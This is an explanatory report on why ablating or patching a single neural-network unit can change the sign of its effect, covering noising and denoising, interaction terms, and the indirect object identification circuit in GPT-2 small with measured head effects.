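# Why removing one unit of a neural network can help in one context and hurt in another

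## What it means to remove or patch one unit

Ablation and activation patching are two methods for finding out what a single part of a neural network contributes to its output. In an ablation, researchers switch the part off while the network runs and measure how the output changes. In activation patching, they replace the part's value with the value it takes on a different input. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that examines the insides of trained networks to work out which algorithms they carry out. Either experiment usually yields one number per part, but that number depends on the conditions of the experiment, sometimes so heavily that removing the same part lowers performance in one setting and raises it in another.

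### The parts of a transformer

The smallest part of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The output is its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token's position, and updates these vectors layer by layer. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Each layer also has one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each position separately.

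Attention heads move information between positions. A head gives a weight to the vector at the current position and to each earlier one, gathers information from them according to those weights, and adds the result to the vector at the current position (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). When most of the weight falls on one token, researchers say the head "attends to" that token.

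Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the picture of all this that later circuit research builds on. In their picture the vector at each position is a residual stream: a running sum that starts as the token's embedding (the vector that the model stores for that token) and to which every head and every MLP adds its output. If $x$ is the stream as it enters an attention layer of GPT-2 small, and $h_j(x)$ is the output of head $j$, the stream leaves the layer as

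$$x + h_1(x) + h_2(x) + \dots + h_{12}(x)$$

No part of the network erases what earlier parts have written, though a later part can add a vector that cancels it. An early head's output can therefore reach any later layer, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Removing that head may change the input of everything downstream at once.

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream (layer normalization) and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token. Many experiments score the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the right token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. When the difference is zero, the two tokens are equally probable, and each additional point multiplies the odds of the right token over the wrong one by about 2.7.

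Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this score more than the alternatives, partly because a difference between two logits corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, the running sum. Each head's share of the difference can therefore be measured as the dot product $v \cdot d$, where $v$ is the head's output and $d$ is the right token's vector in the final matrix minus the wrong token's. This share may differ from the effect of removing the head. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) distinguishes the two because the final rescaling and later processing of the head's output can be nonlinear.

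In this report, a "unit" is any single part of a network that an experimenter can intervene on: a neuron, an attention head, or one direction in activation space. Calling something a unit doesn't imply that it has a particular meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components, which are places where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads because its designers chose that number, and each head doesn't necessarily have a single function that can be named.

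### Ablation, patching and the sign of an effect

An ablation takes two runs on the same input. The experimenter first runs the network untouched and records a score. In the repeat run, a piece of code replaces the unit's activation with a value meant to remove its contribution, such as zero or an average over many inputs, and the rest of the calculation carries on from there. The effect of the unit is then

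$$\text{effect} = \text{score with the normal activation} - \text{score with the replacement}$$

A positive effect means the unit helps, and a negative effect means it hurts. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 with a head in place. If it falls to 3.0 without the head, the effect is +0.5; if it rises to 4.0, the effect is −0.5. Published tables often list the change in score after removal instead, which reverses every sign.

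To remove one attention head, code has to zero the head's result before the layer's shared output matrix mixes it with the results of the other heads. After the mixing, every number in the vector combines contributions from all the heads, so zeroing a slice of it doesn't isolate one head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares the two versions on a controlled copying task. The effects they assigned to the heads were practically uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The faulty version is an easy mistake to make, so an ablation result is worth little unless the reader knows whether the code zeroed the head before or after the mixing.

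Activation patching requires a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, and a matched corrupted prompt, on which the behaviour is absent or different. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the other and overwrites the chosen unit's activation with the saved one. Either prompt can supply the saved activation.

| Procedure | Prompt that runs | Value put into the unit | Effect of the unit |
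|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | clean | zero, an average or the like | untouched score − score after replacement |
| Noising | clean | its activation on the corrupted prompt | untouched score − score after replacement |
| Denoising | corrupted | its activation on the clean prompt | score after replacement − untouched score |

The subtraction is reversed for denoising because the replacement inserts the clean activation. In all three rows, a plus sign means that the score is higher with the clean activation than without it. Heimersheim and Nanda interpret noising as a test of whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), noising is the current default for measuring how important a unit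 is.

Patching lets the experimenter choose what information to remove. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and the activations encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence is about a location. Zeroing a unit removes whatever it contributes to all three. Replacing its activation with the one from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark information and keeps the rest, so the result reflects only the difference between the two prompts.

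All of these procedures measure a total effect unless the experimenter takes further steps. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) explains the term with a small graph in which A influences B both directly and through C. Setting A to a new value shows the sum of both influences, which is the total effect. To isolate the direct influence, the experimenter changes only the value that B receives from A and leaves C's input unchanged. When someone ablates a head in the middle of a transformer, the measured effect includes any resulting changes in the outputs of later heads.

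### The IOI task and its circuit

Much of the evidence on changing effects comes from one small task, called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the natural wrong answer is "John", the subject. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the logit difference between the right and wrong names averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. For comparison, they used the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and no answer stands out.

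Wang and colleagues traced effects back from the logits and found a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's parts that is responsible for a behaviour. The circuit finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. It has 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups. When they replaced the heads outside the circuit with averages, it still reached 87% of the full model's logit difference.

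- Previous-token heads act at "went" and write there that the preceding token was "John".
- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first one and write its position.
- Induction heads also act at the second "John"; they attend to "went", which the previous-token heads have marked, and so signal the repetition by another route.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the final "to" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John".
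- Name mover heads attend from the final "to" to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its logit.
- Backup name mover heads do not normally copy the right name to the output, but take over that role when the name movers are missing.
- Negative name mover heads attend to a name too, but write the opposite of it, which lowers its logit.

Nine of the heads belong to the first three groups, and the rest are four S-inhibition heads, three name movers, eight backup name movers and two negative name movers. Researchers write L9H9 for head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero. The negative name movers make the right answer less likely on ordinary IOI prompts. It is not settled why training produces such heads, but Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

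GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but researchers keep returning to its IOI circuit because Wang and colleagues knocked out whole groups of heads as well as single ones, and few have repeated that work elsewhere. Vaidvanathan and colleagues regard the circuit as the closest thing to a ground truth for a realistic language model.

### Where the practice comes from

Neuroscientists used this reasoning long before anyone applied it to language models. In a lesion study, they infer what a brain region does from what a patient or an animal can no longer do after damage to it. Researchers who ablate part of a network make the same inference, but they can undo the damage and try again.

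Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed a second idea from neuroscience, the selectivity of single cells. They gave each unit in an image classifier an index from 0 (the same average activity for every class of image) to 1 (active for only one class, such as cats). Then they clamped units to a fixed value and measured the damage to the network's performance. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In a convolutional network trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, it was −0.428, meaning that more selective units tended to matter less. These results suggest that what a unit responds to is poor evidence of how its removal will affect the network.

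A year later, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied single-unit ablation to attention heads. One of their models, which translated English into French, scored 36.05 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human reference translations. One at a time, they zeroed each of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence. Only 8 removals changed the score significantly, and half of those raised it. The improvements were small, between 0.15 and 0.24 points, and the largest loss was 0.53. At their threshold of p < 0.01, chance alone would produce about one "significant" result in 96 tests, so noise is unlikely to account for all eight.

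From this they concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". That qualifier matters, because the score fell by 13.56 points when they kept only the best of the 16 heads in the last layer that connects the encoder to the output side. The 2026 review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* omits the qualifier when it describes the method as removing a head, measuring the change in performance, and inferring whether the head is necessary.

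### What a measured effect depends on

Four conditions stand behind every number of this kind: the input, the state of the other units, the replacement value and the score.

Michel and colleagues tested whether the effect of removing a head depends on the input by repeating their ablations on test sets from other domains. The effects on the original and new test sets correlated at above 0.5. The effects were therefore related, but a correlation of that size still allows some heads to matter in one kind of text and hardly at all in another.

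*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer can make another compensate. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that some heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit go from hurting to helping once other heads are removed.

Researchers have chosen different replacement values. Wang and colleagues switched from zeros to averages because zeros made their results noisy, but Morcos and colleagues had found that averages did more damage than zeros.

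The choice of score affects the result even before any unit is removed. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of IOI prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on the same task, presumably because it requires "Mary" to be more probable than every other token, not just "John".

A change in the sign of an effect can matter more than a larger change in its size. A head whose effect shrinks from +2 to +0.3 between two settings still helps in both. A head that goes from +0.3 to −0.3 changes much less, but the conclusion that it supports the behaviour would be wrong in the second setting. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite an epidemiological study with a similar reversal, in which drinking alcohol promoted infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people but protected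 older people against it. Averages can hide such reversals, since a unit that helps on half the inputs and hurts equally on the other half has an average effect of zero. When Michel and colleagues estimated the importance of heads for pruning, they took absolute values so that positive and negative contributions would not cancel.

We also cannot tell from a different effect whether the unit itself did anything different. Its weights are the same in every run, so it always computes the same function of its input. Its output can change because its input changes, or its output can stay the same while the rest of the network uses it differently. A backup name mover, as Wang and colleagues describe it, changes its output when the name movers are ablated, because it begins to copy a name that it did not copy before. A negative name mover could switch from hurting to helping while performing the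 same operation. It lowers the logit of whichever name it attends to, which reduces the logit difference if that name is the right answer but would raise it if the head attended to the wrong name. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to record the head's attention and output in both settings as well as the score.

Wang and colleagues built prompts that come close to such a case. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the opening, which names both people, and the final part about John's gift, so that both names occur twice. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23% of the time. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the logit difference was 3.64. On the prompts with two Marys, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The heads seem to have had their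 usual effect, which on these prompts partly works against the right answer. But Wang and colleagues did not report ablating the heads on these prompts, and they write that they do not fully understand the mechanism, so it remains open whether the heads' effect only shrank or changed sign.

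## How a unit's effect can depend on the rest of the network

Activation patching can separate what a unit does from how the rest of the network responds to it. Noising and denoising swap the same two activations of a unit, but the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt in noising and on the corrupted prompt in denoising. If they change the score by different amounts, the difference must come from the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues turned this comparison into a general account of why a unit's effect changes.

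### Four runs of one network

Information from the prompt can reach the output through a unit $M$ or around it, by a route called the unit's bypass. For an attention head, the bypass is the residual stream entering the head's layer plus the outputs of the other heads in that layer. For an MLP, it is the residual stream entering the MLP. Every unit in a transformer has a bypass because the residual stream is a running sum, so patching $M$ replaces one term and the others continue unchanged.

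Write $a$ for the clean input, $a'$ for the corrupted input, $M(a)$ for the unit's activation on the clean input and $Y(a)$ for the score there. Since $M$ and its bypass can each carry clean or corrupted values, there are four possible runs:

| Run | Bypass | Unit $M$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untouched | clean | clean | $Y(a)$ |
| Noising | clean | corrupted | $Y(a, M(a'))$ |
| Denoising | corrupted | clean | $Y(a', M(a))$ |
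| Corrupted, untouched | corrupted | corrupted | $Y(a')$ |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the effect that denoising measures the pure indirect effect:

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

They call the effect that noising measures the natural indirect effect:

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

The two differ by the interaction:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

Writing out the terms gives $\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$, so INT is how much the unit's effect changes when its bypass goes from corrupted to clean. Anyone who has both noised and denoised a unit can find INT by subtracting one result from the other.

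The names come from mediation analysis, a branch of statistics concerned with how much of a cause's influence on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable. They can mislead readers who know that field. The natural indirect effect that the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 2001 is the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call PIE. They use NIE for the noising effect, which includes the interaction.

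The same four runs also account for the whole difference between the two prompts. If PDE, the pure direct effect, is the gain from making only the bypass clean, $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$, then

$$Y(a) - Y(a') = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}$$

The interaction term (INT) depends on both the unit and its bypass, and no calculation can attribute it to just one of them. The unit's measured effect includes all of INT under noising and none of it under denoising.

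Ablation with zeros or averages doesn't allow this decomposition. No single input produces the average activation over many prompts, so there is no matching corrupted run in which to restore the clean activation.

### Three toy cases

Suppose $M$ and its bypass each carry a 1 on the clean input and a 0 on the corrupted input, and the score is a logical function of these two values.

| Score is 1 when | $Y(a)$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | $Y(a', M(a))$ | $Y(a')$ | PIE | INT | NIE |
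|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ **or** the bypass is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| $M$ **and** the bypass are 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| **exactly one** of them is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | −2 | −1 |

In the OR case, $M$ can produce the behaviour on its own, but corrupting it in the clean run changes nothing because the bypass carries the same signal. In the AND case, $M$ cannot produce the behaviour on its own, but corrupting it in the clean run removes the behaviour. If the score were the sum of the two signals, PIE and NIE would both be +1 and INT would be zero.

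The sign of $M$'s effect reverses only in the last case, exclusive-or, where a 1 from $M$ raises the score if the bypass carries a 0 and lowers it if the bypass carries a 1.

The noising effect (NIE) is the denoising effect (PIE) plus INT, so the two effects have opposite signs only if INT opposes PIE and is larger in size. Redundancy cannot cause this reversal, because a bypass that duplicates what $M$ supplies can at most leave $M$ with nothing to add, which puts NIE somewhere between PIE and zero. A reversal requires the unit's normal output to be harmful when the rest of the network is in its normal state. The name mover head L9H6 in the IOI circuit meets this condition, with a PIE of +1.085 and an INT of −1.558, giving an NIE of −0.473.

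Exclusive-or is an artificial example, because the clean and corrupted scores are equal and nobody would pick such a pair of prompts to study. A reversal can also occur when the scores differ. Suppose the score depends on the strength $s$ of one signal in the stream as $2s - s^2$, which peaks at $s = 1$. $M$ and its bypass each contribute 0.8 to $s$ on the clean prompt and nothing on the corrupted one. The score is then 0 with neither contribution (the corrupted prompt), 0.96 with one, and 0.64 with both (the clean prompt), so PIE is +0.96 and NIE is −0.32. Either contribution alone brings $s$ close to the peak, and the two together overshoot it.

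### AND, OR and what they leave out

Heimersheim and Nanda use the AND and OR cases to show why noising and denoising find different units. Noising reveals both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. They suggest that AND structures arise in transformers when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures when heads work in parallel, as backup heads do.

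One worked example is an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words' embeddings are necessary. Denoising the head has no effect, because its clean output puts "Nobel" next to a random word instead of "Peace", which would have reached the neuron through the residual stream. Denoising the neuron restores the answer, because its clean activation already contains the result of everything upstream.

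Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such gates in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They searched for important edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input, once by noising and once by denoising. They labelled an edge AND if they found it only by noising, OR if they found it only by denoising, and ADDER (their term for inputs that simply add up) if they found it both ways.

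To check the AND, OR and ADDER labels, researchers removed either one or two edges leading into the same component, 30 times per component, and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. Removing two AND edges had about the same effect as removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, and removing a second ADDER edge added substantially to the effect of removing the first. The OR edges almost always came from heads with the same function in the IOI circuit, while AND edges tended to join heads with different functions. This would be expected if OR gates are backups and AND gates are steps that depend on each other.

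OR gates also make the results of a search depend on the order in which it tests edges. A common method tests edges one at a time and discards those whose removal changes little. When it tests the first edge of an OR gate, it finds no effect and discards that edge. The other edge now carries the signal alone, so the method keeps it. If the method had tested the edges in the opposite order, it would have kept the first edge and discarded the second. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits per method from different random starting points, and the circuits varied more when the search used noising alone than when it combined noising with denoising.

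The proportions of the three gates are less informative. A greedy search returned nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, but a method that learns which edges to keep returned far more ADDER edges. The labels are also accurate only if both searches return lists of about the same length. Otherwise, some ADDER edges are mislabeled as AND or OR.

A more serious limit is that no gate in this scheme can reverse the sign of an effect. Chen and colleagues write that any circuit can be represented with their three gates, but in a network of AND, OR and addition gates, switching an input on never lowers the output. The scheme therefore cannot represent exclusive-or, or any head that helps in one state of the network and hurts in another. Chen and colleagues' measurements could not have revealed this gap, because they scored removals by KL divergence, which measures how far the output distribution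 moves but not whether the right answer became more or less likely. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a relationship in the IOI circuit that doesn't fit the scheme. The negative name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads, as in an AND gate, but their effect is harmful.

### Interaction as curvature

Logic gates describe units that are either on or off, but real activations are vectors with continuous values. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derived a formula for INT that applies to these vectors. Their derivation starts from the fact that all later layers receive $M$ and its bypass as one sum.

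Let $\Psi(z)$ be the score as a function of the stream $z$ at the point where $M$ writes to it, so that $\Psi$ stands for everything the later layers do. Let $z'$ be the stream in the corrupted run. Going from the corrupted to the clean prompt changes the unit's output by $\delta_M$ and the bypass by $\delta_B$. The four runs are then four values of one function:

$$\text{INT} = \big[\Psi(z' + \delta_M + \delta_B) - \Psi(z' + \delta_B)\big] - \big[\Psi(z' + \delta_M) - \Psi(z')\big]$$

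The left bracket is NIE and the right bracket is PIE. Both measure the change in score over the same step $\delta_M$, taken from different starting points. They are equal if the slope of $\Psi$ along $\delta_M$ is the same at both, and they differ if that slope changes on the way from $z'$ to $z' + \delta_B$. A change in slope is a second derivative. Adding up the slope along the step $\delta_M$, and then the change in slope along $\delta_B$, gives

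$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \, \bar{H} \, \delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram that has the four runs as its corners. In words, the interaction is the change in the unit, times the curvature of the later computation, times the change in the bypass. The overshoot example has a second derivative of −2 everywhere, and the formula gives 0.8 × (−2) × 0.8 = −1.28, which is exactly the difference between −0.32 and +0.96.

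The size of INT is at most the length of $\delta_M$ times the length of $\delta_B$ times the largest curvature in the parallelogram. A small patch in a nearly straight region therefore produces little interaction, but a large patch can produce more.

INT is zero if changing the prompt leaves either the unit or its bypass unaffected. It is also zero if the two contributions to the score add up, as they do when $\Psi$ is a linear function plus a constant over the whole parallelogram. INT can be zero even when none of these conditions holds, because positive and negative curvature can cancel by accident. A near-zero INT on one pair of prompts is therefore weak evidence that the unit acts independently on other pairs.

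The curvature has to come from the nonlinear parts of the network, because a purely linear network has none. A transformer has several.

Normalization can reverse the sign of a unit's effect. The model rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer and once more at the end, so anything that lengthens the stream shrinks the share of everything already in it. Suppose the stream has two numbers, the first is the signal for the right answer, and the model divides by the vector's length. A unit adds (0.1, 1). If the stream holds (1, 0) without the unit, adding the unit lowers the rescaled signal from 1 to 0.74; if it holds (0, 1), the signal rises from 0 to 0.05. The unit's vector points slightly towards the right answer in both cases, but in the first it dilutes a strong signal that was already there.

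An attention head computes how much to attend to each earlier position by multiplying a query from the current position with a key from the earlier one. If $M$ supplies part of the query and the bypass supplies the matching part of the key, their product is large only when both parts are present, which is an AND. The softmax function then turns these products into weights that sum to one. Once a head puts 99% of its attention on "Mary", another unit that also raises attention to "Mary" can add at most one percentage point, so the result resembles an OR.

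Newer models such as Llama 3 use gated MLPs, which compute two values from the residual stream, pass one through a smooth activation function and multiply it by the other. A unit that affects only one of these values may not change the product until something else moves the other away from zero. GPT-2 uses a simpler version, in which each neuron multiplies its input by a number that rises smoothly from about 0 to about 1 as that same input increases.

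Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that all these operations are smooth enough for the formula to hold for a whole transformer. Because $\Psi$ includes every later layer, it also includes any later head whose output changes when $M$ is removed. Compensation by other units is one source of the curvature, but a model can have large interactions without having any backup units.

### How much it matters in practice

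The size of the problem varies widely between tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared how NIE and PIE rank the components of a model. On subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose the verb form that fits the subject, the rank correlation was 0.996, so noising and denoising would produce nearly the same ranking. On IOI it was 0.509. In GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, the IOI correlation was only 0.15, so the two methods would lead researchers to very different conclusions about which components matter most.

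They also tested transformers that a tool called Tracr had compiled from short human-written programs, so their weights were not learned through training. Of the 129 cases, 99 had no interaction. The conditions for a vanishing INT therefore do occur in transformers, but this result gives little evidence that they occur in trained ones.

The figure of 0.509 comes from the ABC corruption, whose prompts have three unrelated names and no repetition. When the corrupted prompt instead swaps a token for another of the same kind, the interactions become much smaller and the two rankings nearly agree. The drawback is that all four induction heads then drop out of the top 26 by NIE, including L5H5, which ranks second under ABC. This is probably because a name still repeats in such prompts, so the heads that signal repetition change little. Their $\delta_M$ is therefore small, which makes the interaction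 in the formula small however much they contribute to the task.

Dropping INT and ranking units by PIE doesn't solve the problem either. Under the ABC corruption, PIE leaves out most of the heads that detect the repeated name, because later heads can use these heads' signal only when they also have information from the rest of the clean prompt.

### Groups of units

INT describes how a unit interacts with its whole bypass at once. To find out which other units are involved, an experimenter has to ablate them together. Let $Y(A)$ be the score with unit $A$ ablated, $Y(A,B)$ the score with both ablated and $Y(\emptyset)$ the score of the intact model. The cross-interaction of the pair is

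$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = \underbrace{\big[Y(A) - Y(A,B)\big]}_{\text{effect of } B \text{ without } A} - \underbrace{\big[Y(\emptyset) - Y(B)\big]}_{\text{effect of } B \text{ with } A}$$

It is symmetric, so $A$'s effect changes by the same amount when $B$ is removed. A positive value means each unit matters more without the other, and a negative value means each matters less.

Cross-interaction has the opposite sign to INT because INT compares a clean background with a corrupted one, whereas cross-interaction compares an ablated background with an intact one. If two units form an OR gate, INT is −1 and the cross-interaction is +1. If they form an AND gate, INT is +1 and the cross-interaction is −1.

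Cross-interaction also reintroduces an ambiguity that the four runs removed. Ablating $A$ changes the input of any later unit $B$, so a change in $B$'s effect may reflect a change in $B$'s own output.

Another GPT-2 small circuit handles prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should give higher probability to endings greater than 32. Michael Hanna and colleagues, who described this circuit in 2023, saw the early MLPs mostly as a chain in which each one relies on those before it. In a chain, ablating an early MLP removes part of the input to the later ones, so every cross-interaction should be negative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues confirmed this for the first MLP (MLP0), whose cross-interactions with the next three ranged from −0.286 to −0.391. But MLP1 and MLP2 had a cross-interaction of +0.216. Ablating MLP1 alone lowered the score by 0.374, and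 ablating MLP2 alone lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the two losses combined. With MLP1 already ablated, the effect of ablating MLP2 grew from 0.517 to 0.733. The two MLPs partly do the same job, so ablating either one alone understates its contribution.

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) treated it as normal for a neuron's effect in an image classifier to depend on the other neurons. They point out that most networks have many more neurons than they need, so removing one often changes almost nothing, but removing several together often does more damage than the sum of their individual effects. They therefore ranked neurons and removed them cumulatively.

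Training partly determines how much a network depends on individual neurons. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks, with two hidden layers of ten neurons, either to copy one of two input bits or to compute their exclusive-or. They estimated how much of each neuron's information was synergistic, or available only in combination with other neurons, and then zeroed neurons in order of synergy. Removing the most synergistic neurons did the most damage, especially for exclusive-or. Some of the networks had been trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and so encourages redundant copies of information. On the copying task, these networks kept working until more than half of their neurons had been removed. The exclusive-or networks stayed fragile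 because the task requires both bits, and extra copies of one cannot replace the other.

Ablating a group of units together can miss an interaction if the group leaves out some of the units involved. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested the three name movers of the IOI circuit, starting from an intact logit difference of 2.57. Ablating the heads one at a time lowered it by a total of 0.30, and ablating them jointly lowered it by 0.28. By this measure, the three heads barely interact with one another and have little effect. When the ablated set also includes the backup name movers, the joint drop is far from the sum of the single drops, while a random set of the same size remains roughly additive. The name movers interact mainly with heads outside their own group, so tests within the group could not reveal the interaction.

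For larger groups, Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the joint effect is the sum of all single effects plus one cross-interaction term for every subset of two or more units. The number of terms grows quickly with group size. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form 325 pairs but more than 67 million subsets of two or more heads, which is probably too many for most researchers to test.

Scores for pairs can also fail to capture interactions among larger groups. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, proved this for an exclusive-or of three random bits, whose output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Any two of the bits give no information about the output without the third. Some established scores for pairwise interaction are zero for every pair in this system, and others give +1/4 or −1/4, which a reader would mistake for real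 pair effects. The proof covers this example and similar systems, where all of the interaction is among three or more inputs, and Aghilar and colleagues don't claim that pair scores always fail.

They recommend measuring what a unit adds with many different sets of other units present, and reporting the smallest gain, the gain when the unit is alone and the largest gain, rather than one number per pair. In the two-signal toy cases, these gains are 0, 1 and 1 for OR; 0, 0 and 1 for AND; and −1, 1 and 1 for exclusive-or. The negative minimum for exclusive-or shows that adding one signal lowers the output when the other is present. When Aghilar and colleagues tested every combination of ten heads on the IOI task, L9H6 had a negative minimum, which agrees with its negative noising effect.

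When a network has more than a few dozen units, there are too many contexts to test them all. A unit that helped in every context tested may therefore still hurt in an untested one, whereas a single context in which it reliably lowers the score is enough to prove that it can hurt.

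## Heads in GPT-2 that switch between hurting and helping

In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, two attention heads hurt performance when the three name movers are working and help when the name movers are ablated. Wang and colleagues noticed the first of these reversals in 2022 while checking for something else.

### Removing the name movers

Most types of head in the circuit come in several copies, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three known ones (L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0) at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. These heads copy "Mary" to the output, so ablating them should have removed most of the model's preference for the right name.

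They then measured the direct effect of every remaining head, meaning the part of its effect that reaches the logits without passing through another head. Several heads that had slightly favoured "Mary" were now the main contributors. Both negative name movers did less harm than before, and the direct effect of one of them, L10H7, had become positive. Wang and colleagues reported this in an appendix and wrote that the reason and mechanism were still unclear.

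The eight backup name movers come from the same experiment. Wang and colleagues chose heads that belonged to no other group and had a direct effect above 2% after the ablation, a cut-off they called arbitrary. This criterion doesn't require that a head mattered less before the ablation. Four of the heads behave like name movers even in the intact model, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. L11H2 attends mostly to the first "John" and raises the logit of "John", the wrong answer.

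### The 2026 measurements

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the circuit again with 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each pair has an ordinary IOI prompt and an ABC prompt (three unrelated names) from the same template. They noised and denoised all 144 heads one at a time, at every position. They then noised some of the heads again with the three name movers already noised. All the measured effects are total effects.

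The table lists the effects of one negative name mover and all eight backups. For the backups, the effect without the name movers is the intact effect plus the published cross-interaction.

| Head | Group | Effect in the intact model | Effect without the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.25 | +0.27 | +1.52 |
| L11H2 | backup | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.60 |
| L10H2 | backup | +0.05 | +0.31 | +0.26 |
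| L10H6 | backup | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| L11H9 | backup | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| L9H7 | backup | +0.34 | +0.36 | +0.03 |
| L10H1 | backup | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| L9H0 | backup | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| L10H10 | backup | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.02 |

Removing L10H7 from the intact model raises the logit difference by 1.25, but removing it once the name movers are gone lowers it by 0.27. L11H2 reverses in the same direction, and its effect changes by more than sampling error can explain (0.596 ± 0.044, 95% confidence interval). When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated only L9H9, the name mover with the largest denoising effect, L11H2's effect changed by 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero, so that test alone would have missed the reversal.

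The changes in the eight backup heads add up to 1.06, and L11H2 accounts for more than half of that. The largest single contribution to the backup effect therefore comes from a head that previously worked against the right answer. This share is approximate because adding the changes ignores interactions among the backups.

Three of the four backups that resemble name movers (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) hardly respond when the name movers are removed. L9H0 could not have responded much, because it is in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third, so its output doesn't depend on theirs. L10H10's lack of response is more surprising, because its effect is +0.48 under denoising and only +0.11 under noising, which suggests redundancy with the name movers. But if they made it redundant, its effect should have grown without them, so some other part of the network must account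 for the gap.

L10H6 is a clearer example of a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that it already attends to "Mary" in the intact model, with an average weight of 0.29, and that its direct contribution to the logit difference grows from +0.07 to +0.21 after the name movers are removed. A randomly chosen comparison head stayed near zero. L10H6 helps in both settings, so ablating it only in the intact model would underestimate its importance but give the correct sign for its effect.

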